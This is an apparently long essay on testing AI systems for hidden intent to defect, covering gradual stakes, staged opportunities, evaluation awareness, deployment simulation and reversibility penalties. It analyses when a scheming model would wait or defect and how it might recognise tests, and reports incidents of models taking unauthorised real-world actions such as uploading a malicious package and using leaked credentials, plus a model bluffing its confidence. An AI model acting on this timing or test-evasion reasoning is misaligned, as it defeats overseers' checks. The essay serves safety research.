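An agent deciding whether to defect must also consider what happens if it is caught. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, define trust as reduced monitoring. In one of their strategies, a player checks its partner's every move until the partner has cooperated often enough, then checks only with probability *p* in each round. If a check reveals a defection, the player goes back to checking every round and answers defection with defection. In another strategy, built to exploit this one, a player cooperates until it has earned trust and then always defects.

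Suppose 50 rounds remain once trust is established, continued cooperation earns 1 point a round, and defecting while the other player cooperates earns 2. Under Perret and colleagues' formula, a defector whose partner checks 10% of rounds can expect about 20 points before the partner stops cooperating, compared with 50 from cooperating throughout. If the partner checks only 2% of rounds, the defector can expect about 64 points, more than it would get by cooperating. Moderate monitoring after the trial can therefore deter an agent that the trial failed to expose, but only if someone can still punish the agent in later rounds. Nobody can after a decisive defection, so a check has to stop the attempt itself.

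The waiting rule assumes that any defection ends the relationship, but that happens only if somebody notices. An agent that can take $5 unnoticed can steal now and still steal later, so it may well defect early without the firm learning anything. Raising the stakes gradually therefore works as a test only if the checks at the low stages are good enough to catch small thefts.

The rule also assumes that an agent's gain is proportional to the stakes, which may not be true. If the agent's satisfaction rises with the square root of the money it steals, stealing four times as much is only twice as good. Stakes could then grow by 23% a stage without making it worthwhile for an agent with δ = 0.9 to wait, and the billionfold climb would take about half as many stages. But if the agent wants something that only a decisive opportunity can provide, no schedule of intermediate sums would tempt it, however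 impatient it was, unless some of the money helped it towards that aim.

### Sticking to the schedule

A slow climb also requires a patient developer. Hua and Watson describe a schedule under which all the bad agents betray in the first period, because the stakes rise too slowly afterwards to make waiting worthwhile. The principal can then be sure that any agent that cooperated in the first period is good, so she has no reason to continue the slow climb and would rather move to full trust in the second. A bad agent that foresaw this would cooperate in the first period and betray in the second.

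The schedule therefore exposes bad agents only if they believe the principal will keep to it after it seems to have served its purpose. This is why Watson's results depend on whether the partners can renegotiate. Bad agents reveal themselves quickly under a binding plan, but the principal can't get such a clear early test if the plan isn't binding. In Hua and Watson's model, the betrayals are then spread out over time as the stakes rise.

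Companies that develop AI would find it hard to make that promise credible. Every stage at which a capable model does only minor work costs its developer money, and a clean record makes the remaining stages look like a waste. If a rival releases a similar model with full access, the pressure to skip stages will grow. A law that fixed the schedule, or an outside body that had to approve each step, could help by taking the decision away from the company. The model would also have to know about the arrangement and believe in it, since its decision whether to defect depends on the opportunity it expects.

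How much a principal should want early exposure depends on how much a betrayal would harm her. In the same model, if her loss from a betrayal is larger than any agent's gain, her preferred schedule makes all the bad agents betray in the first period. If her loss is smaller than the gain of even the least tempted bad agent, she prefers to let them work honestly for as long as possible and accept the betrayal at the end. *Gradualism in a principal-agent interaction* (Baghirov, 2021) also points to the benefit of this honest work, since an agent that probably has different preferences from its principal still acts properly in the early periods to protect its reputation. A firm may reasonably accept a modest theft after ten years of good bookkeeping. But if the final betrayal is decisive, the good years can't make up for it, so the developer should want the bad agents to reveal themselves as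 early as possible.

### How patient would an AI be?

For an AI, δ has at least two parts. One is pure impatience, which an AI may not have. The other is the chance that the agent, or something with the same aims, will still be there to take the later opportunity. If there is a 10% chance that developers will retire or retrain a model between stages, a perfectly patient model that cares only about what it can do itself should act as if δ were 0.9.

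This second part could be well below 1, because developers replace their models often and retraining can change a model's aims even when nobody suspects they are bad. A successor may be more capable and have different aims, which would end the older model's opportunity. A rival company's AI could also seize power first. Monitoring may improve too, so that a defection with a fair chance of success today has a poor one next year. A misaligned model in this position has a reason to act early, on a worse opportunity than it would like, and people would then have a good chance of stopping it and learning from the attempt.

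Early action is also more likely when the chance of success improves slowly. In the discussion of Barak's essay, the imagined AI's odds improve by one percentage point a day, and the waiting rule explains why it might act at about 23%. Going from 1% to 2% doubles the expected gain, so almost any agent would wait. Going from 23% to 24% raises the expected gain by only about 4%, so an agent that discounts by slightly more than that each day would rather act. An attempt at 23% would fail about three times in four, and a failure would be a very valuable warning, though the risk of success is too high for anyone to want a warning this way.

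However, an AI would lose very little by being replaced if it cared about outcomes in the world rather than its own part in them, and expected its successors to share its aims. A model that helps to train its successors might even be able to ensure that they do. Barak's doubt that a model would wait for a later generation is probably justified if successors are trained afresh and their aims are unpredictable, but it is less convincing if successive versions start from the same weights and go through similar training.

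Even a very impatient agent will wait for a large enough prize. The model in the table's first row has an even chance of being replaced at every stage, yet it would wait 19 stages for an opportunity a million times larger. The prospect of replacement therefore makes raising the stakes gradually much more practical, because they can double at each stage, but it does little to make a trial with one big jump at the end more informative.

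Raising the stakes gradually would be useful even if it exposed only some bad agents. If it led half of the patient agents in the earlier Bayesian example to defect early, and the developers caught them, a clean record would reduce the chance that the agent was patient from 5.3% to about 2.7%. The remaining patient agents would be the most patient ones, or those interested only in a decisive opportunity.

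### Starting small in the laboratory

Experiments with people support some of the theory. In *Building rational cooperation on their own*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2018) had pairs of strangers play a prisoner's dilemma twice. In each game, a player could take tokens for himself at face value or give them to his partner at triple the value. The two games shared ten tokens, so playing for four in the first left six for the second. The researchers compared earlier sessions, in which a computer split the tokens between the games at random, with new ones in which the players proposed the split.

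Pairs earned the most when they saved around two-thirds of the tokens for the second game, which roughly doubled the stakes. Players also learned to prefer starting small. In the 20-round sessions, the share who tended to do so rose from 36% in the first six rounds to 54% in the last six. In a 40-round session, it rose from 45% to 64%. Over the last ten rounds of the 20-round sessions, players who chose their own stakes earned about 10% more than those whose stakes the computer set.

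A steeper rise doesn't work because, as Andreoni and colleagues explain, moving more tokens to the second game leaves players with less to lose by cooperating in the first and more to gain by defecting in the second. More of the selfish players then cooperate at first to look trustworthy, so early cooperation becomes a worse predictor of later behavior. This is a small version of the stakes gap in AI trials, with ten tokens at stake. The best split was a compromise between building trust and keeping the first game informative, and many selfish players presumably still passed as trustworthy in the first game.

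Hua and Watson mention another laboratory study, by Ye and colleagues, which used a weakest-link game, where a group does only as well as its least cooperative member. The researchers varied the sequence of stakes and found that groups cooperated more when the stakes started small and rose gradually. This is encouraging for people who want to cooperate but doubt each other, but it is weaker evidence about deliberate deceivers, because a player in a weakest-link game generally gains little by letting the others down.

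*Building trust* (Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, 2021) describes an experiment focused on untrustworthy players. A sender chose between no trust and low, medium or high trust, and a receiver then either returned the trust or defaulted. One of the eight receivers in each session was a computer that always returned the trust. The sender didn't know whether the receiver was the computer or a person who might default. In a simpler version, the sender could choose only no trust or high trust. In all, 684 people took part.

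The payoffs illustrate the waiting rule. In the basic version, a receiver got 42 points for defaulting on low trust, 72 on medium and 80 on high. He got 22 for returning low trust, 36 for returning medium trust, and 15 a round when the sender didn't trust him. Each round counted half as much as the one before. Suppose the sender raises trust one level after each return and stops trusting after a default. A purely selfish receiver then gets a total value of 57 by defaulting on low trust, but 65.5 by returning it and defaulting on medium trust in the next round. At medium trust, defaulting at once is worth 87 and waiting for high trust 83.5. He therefore returns low trust and defaults on medium. The sender would learn very little from low trust alone, while the extra payoff from defaulting on high rather than medium trust is too small to make the receiver wait.

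Most senders followed one of a few patterns, most commonly the gradual approach that the theory predicts. But the option of starting small raised the players' combined earnings in only one of the four pairs of games that Kartal and colleagues compared. In that pair, compared with the basic game, successful trust paid the sender less and three more of the eight receivers were computers that always defaulted. In the other pairs, most senders were willing to trust fully from the start when they could not start small, and the testing phase either brought no benefit or wasted some of the gains.

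When the possible loss is large enough, starting with full trust instead of building it gradually is unreasonable, even for someone who thinks nearly all agents are good. The most a sender could lose in these games was 20 points. In the basic game, where a default on high trust left him with nothing, full trust from the start was worth the risk if at least 15.8% of receivers were trustworthy. Where a default made him lose 20 points, the threshold was 25.6%. If the loss were 10,000 points and everything else stayed the same, the threshold would be 98.7%.

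### An AI that manages its reputation

Whether an AI would play the long game as the theory predicts is a separate question. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studied an AI agent that wants people to keep hiring it. For each of a series of tasks, a user can do the work herself, which takes effort but always succeeds, or pay a smaller fee to the agent, which may fail. She starts out unsure of both the agent's honesty and its ability. Before she decides, the agent, which knows whether it will probably succeed, reports high or low confidence. It gets the fee even if it fails, but if it fails after reporting high confidence, it can lose her trust on the next task.

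Completely honest reporting provably can't be an equilibrium in a game of two tasks. If the user believed every report, she would attribute a failure to bad luck rather than dishonesty, so the agent could claim high confidence on a hard task without risking its reputation for honesty. An agent that cares mostly about the current fee should always bluff.

The researchers then had a language model play the agent and told it the true probability of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it knew it would probably fail. On real tasks, where it had to estimate its own accuracy, it still exaggerated. They calculated that this reporting would eliminate 68% of what the user and the agent could have gained from delegation. Even a user who understood the agent's incentives perfectly could not recover most of that loss, because the reports no longer contained the information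 she needed.

The model took the future into account, but not very precisely. As the current fee became more important, it changed its behaviour much as the theory predicts when its reputation was fragile, but it made the same change when its reputation was secure and it had less reason to be careful. It also did not always bluff when the best strategy was to bluff every time. Arghal and colleagues think it underestimated both how likely the user was to hire it and how safe its reputation would be afterwards.

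These results are mixed for a developer who hopes to expose a bad agent by raising the stakes. A model that already weighs a fee now against trust later has the basic ability that waiting requires. But the model strategized poorly, and an agent that misjudges its own position may defect at a stage where a more skilled one would have waited. It could also wait when the rule says it should defect, so a growth rate tuned to 1/δ wouldn't reliably separate good models from bad ones in practice. The experiment's fees existed only in a prompt, and its theory covers two tasks rather than a long series with rising stakes, so it is better evidence about reputation than about whether a model would wait for a growing prize.

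In the game, the user learns whether the agent can do a task only if she hires it. An agent that expects to fail can avoid a recorded failure by reporting low confidence, so that she does the work herself. In the bookkeeping trial, an agent allowed to pass difficult invoices to the accountant could reach 10,000 clean tasks partly by choosing which ones to attempt. The firm should also count the tasks the agent declined, and assign it some of them anyway while the sums are small.

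## Testing with a staged high-stakes opportunity

Instead of raising the stakes slowly, the bookkeeping firm could build a copy of its payment system with invented balances and no connection to a bank. It would tell the agent that it had sole control of $20 million and watch what the agent did. This is a staged opportunity, a harmless test built to look to the AI like a real chance to defect. If the agent moved the money to its own account, the firm would learn that the agent was willing to steal a large sum, and would lose nothing.

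Carlsmith calls an imitation of a dangerous input a "fake rogue option". If testing AIs with these imitations worked in every case, it would go a long way towards solving generalization without room for mistakes, because developers could see how an AI handles a dangerous input without exposing anyone to the danger. The tests could catch both an AI that behaves well only while it waits for a real chance to defect and one that behaves well sincerely but would change when that chance came.

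Carlsmith doesn't think developers can count on a staged opportunity to fool an AI. An AI that is smarter than its testers may recognize the fake and wait for a real opportunity. Even if the AI is only as smart as its testers, some situations are harder to fake convincingly than to recognize as fake, such as an opportunity that depends on technology nobody has invented yet. He sees some hope in changing the AI's beliefs directly. Researchers who understood a model's internal picture of the world well enough might give it something like a hallucination of an opportunity, without staging one. A cruder method called fuzzing adds noise to the model's weights or internal activity, which might reveal tendencies it would otherwise hide.

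If a staged opportunity catches a model, developers can train on that test until the model passes, or reserve the test for checking the next version. Carlsmith warns that both can produce a model that hides its scheming better, but he expects training on the test to do so much faster. Once a model has been trained on the test, passing it is also weak evidence that the model wouldn't defect given a real opportunity.

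### The safe-to-dangerous shift

The firm's copy can't send money, however realistic it is, because then the opportunity would be real. Any test of an untrusted AI has to limit the harm the AI can do, but a deployed AI is useful only if it can affect the world, which gives it some ability to do harm. Alignment researchers call this difference the safe-to-dangerous shift. Testers can make everything else more realistic, but removing this difference would make the test unsafe.

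A patient agent needs to confidently recognize only a few real opportunities to defect, so tests that are convincing on average may still be too weak. Kovařík, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that test designers need to plan for an AI that reasons this way.

The firm could narrow the gap by giving the agent the real payment system and secretly asking the bank to hold every large transfer for a day. Everything the agent saw would be genuine. This would be a good test for ordinary theft but not for a decisive opportunity, because the firm would be risking everything on a hold that a very capable agent might discover or get around.

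### Why evaluation awareness is hard to measure

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that somebody is testing it. Developers would like to measure it before they rely on a staged opportunity. One way is to compare a new model's behavior in tests with its behavior in deployment, but they don't want to deploy the model until they know it isn't scheming. A fake deployment would be another test, and a capable model could recognize both tests, behave well in both and still defect later. Developers could also search the model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion, but they would still need real deployment data to show that indirect measures like this work.

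Developers might instead argue that their fake test and fake deployment are easier to tell apart than the real ones, and then show that the model can't distinguish even the fake ones. The logic is sound, but developers would need to know how hard the real ones are to tell apart. The model would also have to try its best, and a schemer would have good reason not to.

The difficulty is less surprising given that a reliable measure would solve a good part of inner alignment. Developers could keep improving their tests until no model could tell them from deployment, then train on the same scenarios to remove any bad behaviour they could identify, except for very rare lapses.

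### Using people to set an upper limit

One proposal replaces the untrusted model with a red team, a group of people who play the attacker. The team works in two kinds of environment and tries to tell them apart. The first kind imitates the safe tests. The second is dangerous in the way a deployment is, because the team can run code, submit jobs to a computing cluster and use the internet. Developers can allow this because they trust the people. If skilled people can't distinguish the two kinds, a model of similar ability probably can't either.

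Language models are better than people at picking up faint traces in text, so the team trains a model on labelled records of its own sessions to classify each one as "test" or "deployment". This is safe because the model only labels records and takes no actions. According to the proposal, a model of about expert level is also unlikely to be able to hide its skill from this kind of training.

Several differences between people and models favour the people, which makes the limit more cautious. The main weakness is that the classifier sees the records only after the people have finished, whereas a model might use its feel for text to decide where to look next. Nobody knows how much this would help. The exercise is also expensive. A classifier trained on prompts alone, or on records from a model already on the market, would cost far less and could screen out obviously unrealistic tests, but it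 wouldn't set an upper limit for a stronger model.

The proposal is meant for AI up to about the level of a human expert. Its proponents expect sufficiently superhuman AI to recognize tests, and they hope to use the method earlier to establish that some models are trustworthy enough to help monitor others. They accept that it addresses only one way of scheming and assumes a model with coherent aims. A model that behaved more like an actor who picks a new character for each conversation could pick a bad one without any earlier sign.

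A reader of the proposal objected that an AI needs to attack only once. It could wait through a billion conversations for the most convincing opportunity, and testers could not feasibly run enough cases to learn how convincing that opportunity would be. The objection seems right for an AI that can compare opportunities across many conversations, and it means the number of staged cases matters as much as their quality.

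### How many staged cases deter an agent?

A staged opportunity can be useful even if the agent suspects it, because a suspicious agent still has to decide whether to take the risk. Suppose the agent thinks an opportunity is real with probability *r*. If it defects and the opportunity is real, it gains *G* compared with behaving well. If the opportunity is staged, the developers catch it and it loses *L* compared with behaving well. On average, defecting is worth *rG* − (1 − *r*)*L*, so the agent holds back when

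*rG* < (1 − *r*)*L*

For the earlier agent that defects only above a 20% chance of success, *G* is 80 and *L* is 20, which gives the same threshold for *r*.

If developers stage *N* opportunities for every real one, all equally convincing, and the agent knows this, then *r* is 1/(*N* + 1) and the condition becomes *N* > *G*/*L*. For the agent in the example, five staged cases per real one are enough. If *G*/*L* is 1,000, the developers need more than 1,000 staged cases per real one.

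The requirement that staged cases be as convincing as the genuine opportunity is very hard to meet. If only one staged case in 100 looks as real to the agent, the developers need more than 100,000 of them, and if none does, no number is enough. The most consequential situations are generally the hardest to imitate, and they also require the most staged cases.

The number of staged cases needed also depends on what else the agent stands to gain or lose. An agent that expects its developers to replace it next month has little to lose by getting caught, so *L* is small and the developers need more staged cases. Ordinary security reduces the number. If a real attempt would fail half the time, and the agent would lose *L* when it failed, the agent would expect only about half the gain, and 500 staged cases would be enough instead of 1,001.

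Staging more opportunities can deter a bad agent instead of exposing it. Suppose *G*/*L* is 1,000 and the developers stage only 100 cases for each real one. Defecting is worth the risk, so the agent takes the first opportunity it meets. If the cases come in random order, there is a 99% chance that this one is staged and the agent is caught. With 2,000 staged cases for each real one, the agent would hold back every time. The developers would be safer, but they would learn nothing about its motives and would have to keep staging opportunities for as long as they used it.

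A 1% risk is far too high for a decisive opportunity. The developers could avoid it by staging every opportunity before release, but an agent that knew this would treat them all as fake.

As with Bowman's bumpers, several staged tests add little if the same agents see through all of them. If each of ten tests had an independent 20% chance of tempting a patient agent, passing all ten would cut the earlier Bayesian example's 5.3% probability to 0.6%. If one patient agent in five fell for every test and the other four fell for none, the probability would fall only to 4.3%.

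### What models recognize today

Models are already fairly good at recognizing ordinary tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use and asked 12 models to classify them. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Each company's newest model in the study outscored its older ones, and all three companies have since released stronger models.

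Details of the method affect these scores. All the models judged conversations written by Claude to be more like real use, and which model wrote a conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in their judgements. Asking every model the same questions, instead of choosing the best questions for each, could lower a score by up to 0.08. Li and colleagues also measured only what models can do when asked. A model that can recognize a test might never consider whether it is in one, or might consider it and behave no differently.

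Developers often measure how often a model says, unprompted, that it seems to be in a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares this rate in safety tests with the rate on deployment prompts. For Beam, a new language model, the two rates were similar except in tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety training. This is a good sign that the other tests were realistic, but the report warns that a model may be aware of a test and not mention it.

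Evaluation awareness also tends to rise during training. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, described a short training run meant to reduce scheming. His team removed the examples that showed evaluation awareness at the start, but awareness still rose. He expects this to happen by default when anyone trains modern models with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts.

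Testers can make scenarios harder to recognize as tests. Anthropic rewrote scenarios for Petri, its automated auditing tool, to make them more plausible, and added a classifier to rate their realism. In trials on ten models, both changes lowered the rate of evaluation awareness. For a separate set of case studies, Anthropic chose transcripts in which the model never said it was being tested, but said this was far from enough to rule out subtler awareness.

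### Prompts that look more real

People usually worry that a model will behave better when it recognizes a test, but it may also behave worse because it thinks its actions in a test have no consequences. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) took 371 role-playing scenarios that invite deception and had a language model rewrite each one to sound more like a message from a real user. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to choose among seven rewrites. Earlier researchers had trained the probe to tell test prompts from deployment prompts. The team then gave the original and rewritten scenarios to six models.

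On average, the rewritten prompts lowered the share of deceptive answers by 25.49 percentage points. Honest answers rose by 12.63 points and refusals by 12.82. Deception fell most for Llama 3.3 70B, by 39.08 points, and least for the smaller of two open OpenAI models, by 2.70 points, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

The rewriting seems to have changed more than the realism, so this result may not mean that test-like prompts make models look more deceptive than they would be in use. In one of the original scenarios, the model plays an employee who spreads rumours about a rival, and a colleague asks it a question. In the rewritten version, a user who wants a promotion asks the model how to spread the rumours. A model may be consistent if it plays the employee in the first case and refuses to help the user in the second.

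Most of the new prompts also still looked like tests, since the share the probe classed as deployment-like rose only from 14.8% to 26.4%. The probe may be unreliable. Experiments on a small Llama model in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) suggest that such probes can respond to a prompt's layout instead of its context.

A model's behavior also depends on what it thinks the test is for. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, the model Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of its abilities than when it treated them as a test of its boundaries. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), based on eight experiments with 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured. A model that recognizes a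 staged opportunity as a test therefore won't necessarily behave well. For example, if it thinks a chance to steal passwords is a test of its hacking skills, it may do its best to steal them.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has made tests more realistic by starting them from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and cut each conversation off after a user message. The new model then wrote the next reply. Automated graders checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and after release the researchers compared their forecasts with how the model behaved. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

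GPT-5.2 could hardly tell these simulations from real use. When asked to classify conversations, it labelled 5.12% of the simulated ones and 5.38% of the real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests.

When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 comparable cases. An older method, based on prompts that had caused trouble before, did so in 7. But the simulation's forecasts of GPT-5.4's exact rates were no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences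 between the simulation and the real system, which engineers may be able to fix.

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and networks that keep changing. Running an unreleased model on live systems would risk the harm that the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had a second model simulate the response to each action, using about 120,000 records of coding work by OpenAI's staff. They gave this model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past responses and read-only access to network services. Another model then compared real and simulated sessions and tried to pick out the real one. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the extra material, the figure was 11.6%.

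This is impressively realistic for everyday work, but it doesn't cover rare, severe cases. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. They suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where trouble is likely and correcting for this afterwards. Even that wouldn't work if a new model had capabilities that were never needed in the old conversations.

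A decisive opportunity is an extreme case of that problem because no past conversation contains one to replay. A patient agent also would not reveal its intentions in ordinary conversations, however real they looked.

### Real systems that a model took for fake

The break-ins of 2026 show the opposite error. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said this was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left access open, and the models broke into the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately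 given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions on the internet.

Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded the malicious package to PyPI, considered early on whether its environment was real. It reasoned that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation and continued. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details leaked from that system to access the company's live database.

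In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models believed the targets were part of the exercise. By September it had changed its mind. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, only about 1% of the model's actions were followed by a clear judgment that the evidence came from a real system. The model could recognize a real system, but mostly didn't while working on the task.

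The researchers replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to the upload and added stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with the upload about as often as before. It gave up the original upload only when a message stated outright that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of replays, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

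The other models went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it was attacking a real company but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. Further evidence that the company was real made no difference, but a notice forbidding access reduced the share of replays in which it acted against the site from about 69% to 23%. An internal research model stopped when it realized that its target was real, but this may have been luck, because it continued in most replays from that point.

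Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly described its surroundings as fake in some way, so the result is hard to interpret. If the systems had been real, the newer models might have stopped, or they might have convinced themselves that the systems were fake, as Mythos 5 did.

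These models weren't scheming. Anthropic found no aims beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide anything. But the incidents reveal a weakness in using staged cases as a deterrent. The condition for deterrence assumes an agent expects to lose something if it misbehaves in a test. A model that thinks anything is allowed in a simulation expects to lose nothing, so *L* is zero and no number of staged cases will deter it. Adding more could make things worse by giving the model more reason to think a real system is fake. Anthropic suspects that something like this has already happened, and that its models may assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure because so many of their training environments are simulations.

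A better aim is a model that behaves the same way whether or not it thinks its actions are real. Anthropic has built training tasks with a legitimate obstacle that makes success impossible, and rewards the model only for accepting this and stopping. It left early versions of these tasks out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake. In a later comparison, a version trained on more such tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This training should make a reckless model safer, but it won't expose a model that is waiting for a decisive opportunity to defect, because such a model loses nothing by stopping at an obstacle in a test.

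## Limiting an AI to reversible actions

A developer who can't tell whether an agent is waiting for a better opportunity to defect could try to make sure it never gets one. The bookkeeping firm might let its agent take only actions that people can undo. The agent could draft payments, reorganize the ledger and move money between the firm's own accounts, but it couldn't send money anywhere the bank couldn't recover it. A successful decisive defection is irreversible by definition, so an agent that really could take only reversible actions would never have a decisive opportunity.

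### What it takes to undo something

An action is reversible if people can restore the earlier state without unacceptable effort or harm. Somebody has to notice in time, there has to be a way to undo the action, and the people who would undo it must still have the power to do so.

Deleting a database that has a backup usually counts as reversible, because customers complain within minutes, the backup holds yesterday's data, and the engineers can still log in. But if the firm keeps each backup for only 30 days, and the agent damages a table that nobody opens until the quarterly accounts are due, every good copy is gone by the time anyone notices. The deletion is also permanent if the agent has the password to the backups and erases those too.

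People usually notice a published secret quickly, but they can't make its readers forget it. If the secret is a password, they can change it, which makes the published one useless. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut prefers "irreparable" to "irreversible" because people can adequately repair some things they can't reverse.

A death is irreversible, however quickly someone notices it. Copied model weights are easy to delete from any one computer, but only if people find the copy and control the machine. Persuading a voter is harder to classify. If people realize that an AI changed his mind, they can argue with him until election day, but once the polls close, his vote counts whatever he thinks later.

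The condition about power matters most for defection, because an agent can remove that power through steps that look harmless. Changing an administrator's password is easy to undo while a second administrator can still log in. If the agent also changes the second password, nobody can undo either change. A fixed list of permitted commands can't capture this distinction, because the same command can be reversible or irreversible depending on who can still log in.

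### Counting the options an action destroys

In the late 2010s, researchers tried to turn this idea into a number that an agent could calculate for itself. They wanted agents to avoid damage that nobody had thought to forbid. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measured how many situations an action puts out of reach. Their penalty for being in state *s* instead of a baseline state *s*′ is

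d(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|S|) × the sum, over every state *x*, of max(R(*s*′; *x*) − R(*s*; *x*), 0)

Here |S| is the number of possible states, and R(*s*; *x*) measures how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can eventually reach *x* and 0 otherwise. The baseline might be the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing on its last turn.

In a simple example, a robot has to cross a grid with two rows and three columns, from the top left square to the top right, and there is a vase in the top middle square. The direct route takes two moves and breaks the vase, while the route through the bottom row takes four. The robot can be in any of five squares while the vase is whole and any of six once it is broken, which makes 11 states. Before the vase breaks, the robot can reach all 11, because it could break the vase later. Afterwards it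 can reach only six. Breaking the vase makes the other five unreachable, so it carries a penalty of 5/11, or about 0.45, and no other move carries a penalty. If the robot loses 0.1 points per move, the direct route saves it 0.2 points, so it takes the longer route if its designers multiply the penalty by more than 0.44.

A penalty is more flexible than a ban. An agent told to make an omelette can still break the eggs it needs if the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. The measure also improves on a cruder one based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline. Under the cruder measure, breaking one vase already carries the maximum penalty, so breaking a hundred adds no further penalty.

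### Penalizing gains in power too

Losing options isn't the only thing that should worry a developer. An agent that disables its own off-switch can reach more states afterwards, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage it. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, therefore penalized change in both directions. They gave the agent a set of auxiliary goals and measured how much an action altered its ability to achieve each one:

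penalty(*s*, *a*) = the sum, over every auxiliary goal *i*, of |Q*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − Q*ᵢ*(*s*, nothing)|

Q*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the most the agent can expect to score on goal *i* if it takes action *a* in state *s* and pursues that goal perfectly afterwards. The method, called attainable utility preservation, reduces the agent's reward for its real task by λ × penalty / scale, where λ sets how cautious the agent is and the scale is usually the total it could score on all the auxiliary goals after doing nothing.

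Suppose the robot is back at the top left of the grid with ten turns to go. The vase is gone, and stepping on the top middle square now disables the off-switch. Unless the robot steps there now, its owner will switch it off at the end of this turn. One auxiliary goal gives a point for every turn in the left column, and the other gives a point for every turn in the right column. If the robot does nothing, it can score 1 on the first goal and 0 on the second. If it disables the switch, it can score 9 on the first or 8 on the second. Each score changes by 8, so the penalty is 16, and the scale is 1. With Turner and colleagues' usual λ of 0.67, the robot would lose almost 11 points, far more than the one point it might get for finishing its task.

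The calculation fails if the owner plans to switch the robot off one turn later. The robot can do nothing now, disable the switch next turn, and still score 9 on the first goal and 7 on the second. Acting now instead of waiting makes a difference of only 1 point, and the scale has risen to 16, so the penalty almost disappears. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, a version that compared only single steps disabled the switch for this reason, while a version that looked nine steps ahead left it alone.

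That version avoided the unwanted behaviour in all five of their grid worlds. An ordinary learning agent failed in three, for example by pushing a crate into a corner it couldn't be moved out of, and the original version of relative reachability failed in two. The auxiliary goals were random, and in one test just five were enough. This suggests actions that greatly affect a few arbitrary goals tend to affect most others, including whatever the designers really wanted.

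### What to compare an action with

Both methods rely on a sensible baseline. If the agent compares the world with how it was at the start, it may try to stop other people from changing anything. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a small sushi restaurant in which such an agent took a dish off the conveyor belt to prevent a customer from eating it. If the agent instead compares the world with how it would be had it never acted, it may undo its own work. An agent rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a belt collected the reward, then put the vase back so that it would break, as it would have without the agent.

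Comparing each action with doing nothing for one turn avoids both problems, but doing nothing isn't always safe. A driver on a winding road will crash if he stops steering, so an agent using this baseline would not count an effect as harm if the crash would also cause it, such as coffee spilling on the seats. Krakovna and colleagues suggested following the road as a better baseline, but found it hard to define a baseline that works for every task.

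These methods were developed when researchers mostly studied agents in small grids, and the exact calculations don't scale to the real world. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the second method for language-model agents. The original required the best possible score for every auxiliary goal, and it had no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee about how often the agent would misbehave. In the new version, the agent proposes several actions and scores them by its own preferences. A group of overseers, such as weaker models, also scores each action, and software subtracts a penalty for actions whose scores differ from those of a safe default. This penalty is applied outside the agent, whereas the earlier penalties were part of the agent's reward and so might not restrain an agent that had learned to care about something else.

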